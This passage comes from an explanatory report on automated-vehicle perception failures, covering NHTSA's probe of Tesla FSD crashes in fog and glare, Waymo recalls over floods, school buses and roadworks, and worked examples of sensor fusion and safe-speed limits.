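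The alleged defect is in the software that should detect when the cameras' view is impaired. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD either did not detect common conditions that impaired its view or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's records showed further crashes in similar conditions, in each of which FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The agency's summary does not establish whether the cameras failed to capture those vehicles or the software failed to recognise them.

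Tesla began developing an update to the detection software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In April 2025 the company announced "direct photon counting", which it said eliminates degradation from glare. If this means using raw sensor values, it could recover detail that image processing removes, but not detail lost when the sensor saturates. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know which cars had it.

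In a July 2026 letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, NHTSA also asks about the warnings. A 2024 update had changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA asks how long FSD takes to recognise each condition and alert the driver, and how many of its detections are false. It also requests everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA considers the document relevant to the limits of camera-only driving, but the letter does not describe its contents, and the title alone is weak evidence.

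NHTSA (2026) estimates that the investigation now covers 3,203,754 vehicles. According to Electrek (2026), it has reached engineering analysis, the last stage before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？*, an AI-generated article by 试驾备忘录 (2026) dated 5 December, still describes an investigation and mentions no recall.

Nine crashes are weak evidence of how often FSD fails in fog. NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting, and it has asked for the monthly mileage driven with FSD. Calculating a crash rate for fog would require the mileage driven with FSD in fog, not just the monthly total.

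### Floodwater, school buses and closed lanes

Waymo's driverless taxis use cameras, lidar and radar. Several of the company's recent recalls concern cars that detected a hazard but responded to it incorrectly.

On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car reached a flooded section of a 40 mph road. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. Slowing down makes sense for a puddle, but the car can lose control in deep water even at low speed.

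Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 because cars had stopped for school buses with flashing red lights, then driven on before the lights went off. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo had programmed its cars not to obstruct buses, and a software release in August 2025 changed how they predicted what other road users would do. The software in some cars then classified them as blocking the bus, so they moved off. There were 12 citations and no collisions, and Waymo had updated every car by mid-November.

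The problem continued on 12 January 2026, when a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus in clear daylight and queried a remote worker about whether the bus had active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The human fallback failed even though the car had detected its own uncertainty. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that NHTSA began to examine in November 2026 whether the recall had fixed the defect, since most of the incidents came after the update.

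In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones. On one day in May, seven more in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed off a lane. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes such events to cars that did not recognise the construction zone, prioritised avoiding other hazards, or both. All the affected cars had new software by the end of June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled its whole driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles in November because cars had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

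| Case | Did the car detect the hazard? | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe | yes, 5.6 seconds before impact | stable recognition and prediction |
| Tesla, reduced visibility | late or not at all in some crashes | noticing the degraded view, often with detection |
| Waymo, flood | yes | the decision to continue |
| Waymo, school buses in 2025 | yes | the decision to move off |
| Waymo, Austin | yes, but it was unsure | the remote worker's answer |
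| Waymo, roadworks | in some cases | recognition or priorities |

A certificate against small sensor errors would not have prevented any of the Waymo cases, because it can only prove that such errors don't change the car's decision, whether or not that decision is correct.

### Detection accuracy and crashes

Detector benchmarks measure how many objects the software finds in recorded data. A benchmark by Dong and colleagues (2023), included in the review by Possenti and colleagues, applies 27 synthetic corruptions. In simulated snow, camera-only detectors lost most of their accuracy, while those that combined cameras with lidar lost much less. Complete driving agents also perform worse in poor conditions, and in tests by Mallak and Maalouf, night impaired them much more than moderate rain did.

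The available evidence suggests that a fall in a detector's accuracy is, on its own, a poor predictor of crashes, although none of the closed-loop tests described here measured both under the same weather. In the junction simulations by Nascimento and colleagues, a missed vehicle raised the odds of a collision much more than a phantom vehicle did, but a benchmark may penalise the two errors equally. The manoeuvre also matters. In Yuan and Kurdahi's tests, dropped camera frames did far more harm when overtaking than when following a vehicle.

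The effect of missed detections depends partly on their timing. Suppose two detectors each find a stopped car in 70% of frames. One misses frames at random, so the chance that it misses any given five frames in a row is 0.3⁵ = 0.24%, and software that tracks objects between frames can fill the gaps. The other misses every frame for three seconds out of every ten because of glare. At 20 m/s, the automated car travels 60 m in that time without detecting the stopped car.

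In *SoK*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion from 121 papers on attacks against vehicle sensors. An error does harm only if it survives the combination of sensors and the later steps of tracking, prediction and planning, though those steps can also make it worse. For example, a false vehicle at medium range may be harmless in its current position, but the car can brake hard if the prediction software extends the false vehicle's path into the car's lane.

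### Combining sensors

Sensor fusion merges data from several sensors into one picture. A common method weights each measurement by the inverse of its variance. Suppose a car is 40 m ahead. The radar reports 40 m with a standard deviation of 1 m, and a dazzled camera reports 60 m but still claims a standard deviation of 2 m. The combined estimate is

(40/1² + 60/2²) / (1/1² + 1/2²) = 44 m.

If the system accounted for the rise in the camera's standard deviation to 20 m, the estimate would be 40.05 m. Fusion therefore works much better when the car can detect which sensor has a poor view. But Possenti and colleagues note that fusion methods can mask a degraded sensor without identifying it, and recommend separate fault detection.

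The car also needs a rule for objects that only one sensor reports. In this invented example, the camera detects a stopped car 98% of the time in clear conditions and 40% in glare, and the radar detects it 90% of the time in both. The camera reports one false obstacle per 1,000 km, and the radar reports ten. Glare affects 2% of the distance driven.

| Rule for braking | Missed, clear | Missed, glare | False obstacles per 1,000 km |
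|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 2% | 60% | 1 |
| Either sensor | 0.2% | 6% | 11 |
| Both must agree | 12% | 64% | almost none |
| Camera, or either sensor in glare | 2% | 6% | 1.2 |

Adding a radar under the wrong rule makes the car worse at detecting obstacles than it is with the camera alone. The last rule cuts the miss rate in glare from 60% to 6% with hardly any extra false alarms, but only if the car reliably detects the glare. It does not reduce the 2% miss rate in clear conditions.

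### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor

Tesla removed radar from its cars in 2021 and ultrasonic sensors in 2022. 试驾备忘录 reports that its chief executive, Elon Musk, argues that conflict between sensors creates ambiguity, which is riskier than relying on one kind of sensor. Tesla later developed a high-precision radar and fitted it to some cars, but dropped it because it judged that the radar added more noise than useful signal. The company relies instead on training with data from its large fleet. In November 2026 it released a version of FSD that adjusts speed better in bad weather.

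Part of this case is sound. Cameras are cheap, and they show the colour of a traffic light or the text on a sign, which radar cannot. The false obstacles in the example are dangerous, because needless braking on a motorway can cause a crash. The case is weakest for glare and fog, where the nine crashes are evidence against Tesla's claim that FSD works in all conditions.

Most leading Chinese carmakers combine sensors and treat lidar as a safety backup. An expert at a lidar maker, quoted in the same article, says that unusual road conditions, though rare across the industry, are a certainty for the driver who meets one. Cost used to be the main objection to lidar, but it now appears in cars that sell for about 100,000 yuan.

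Physics and detector benchmarks support using extra sensors in bad visibility, since radar works in sun and fog that blind a camera, but they do not show that a multi-sensor car is safer overall. Comparing Tesla's crashes with Waymo's would not settle that question, because Teslas drive under human supervision almost anywhere, while Waymo's cars drive themselves in areas the company has chosen. Waymo's recalls show that extra sensors do little to help when a car detects a bus but responds wrongly.

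### Noticing a poor view and limiting the drive

A car with several kinds of sensor can detect a degraded camera by comparing their outputs, for instance when the radar tracks a vehicle that the camera does not show. A camera-only car has to detect the problem from the images themselves. It can use a network trained on examples of fog and glare, or check whether lane markings that should be visible at 80 m appear in the image. An image that shows an empty road does not establish that the road is clear, because fog can hide a car.

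An estimate of how far the car can see is more useful than a yes-or-no alarm because it can be used to set a safe speed. A car that reacts within 0.5 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s² can stop within 50 m from about 83 km/h, and within 20 m from about 49 km/h. On a wet road where it can brake at only 4 m/s², the speed from which it can stop within 20 m falls to about 39 km/h. If a human has to take over, the speed must be lower still, since an inattentive driver may need several seconds to react.

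Operators can also rule out dangerous conditions before a journey starts by limiting where and when an automated vehicle may drive. These limits are called its operational design domain. On the day of the flood incident, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads that might flood while it worked on a permanent fix. It also restricted freeway driving for about five weeks after the cars drove between the cones in May. California barred its cars from freeways in November, according to *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026).

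Such limits act quickly and do not depend on the car detecting the hazard, but they reduce service and work only for predictable conditions. A forecast can keep a car off a road that is likely to flood, but a car that rounds a bend into low sun has to detect the glare itself.
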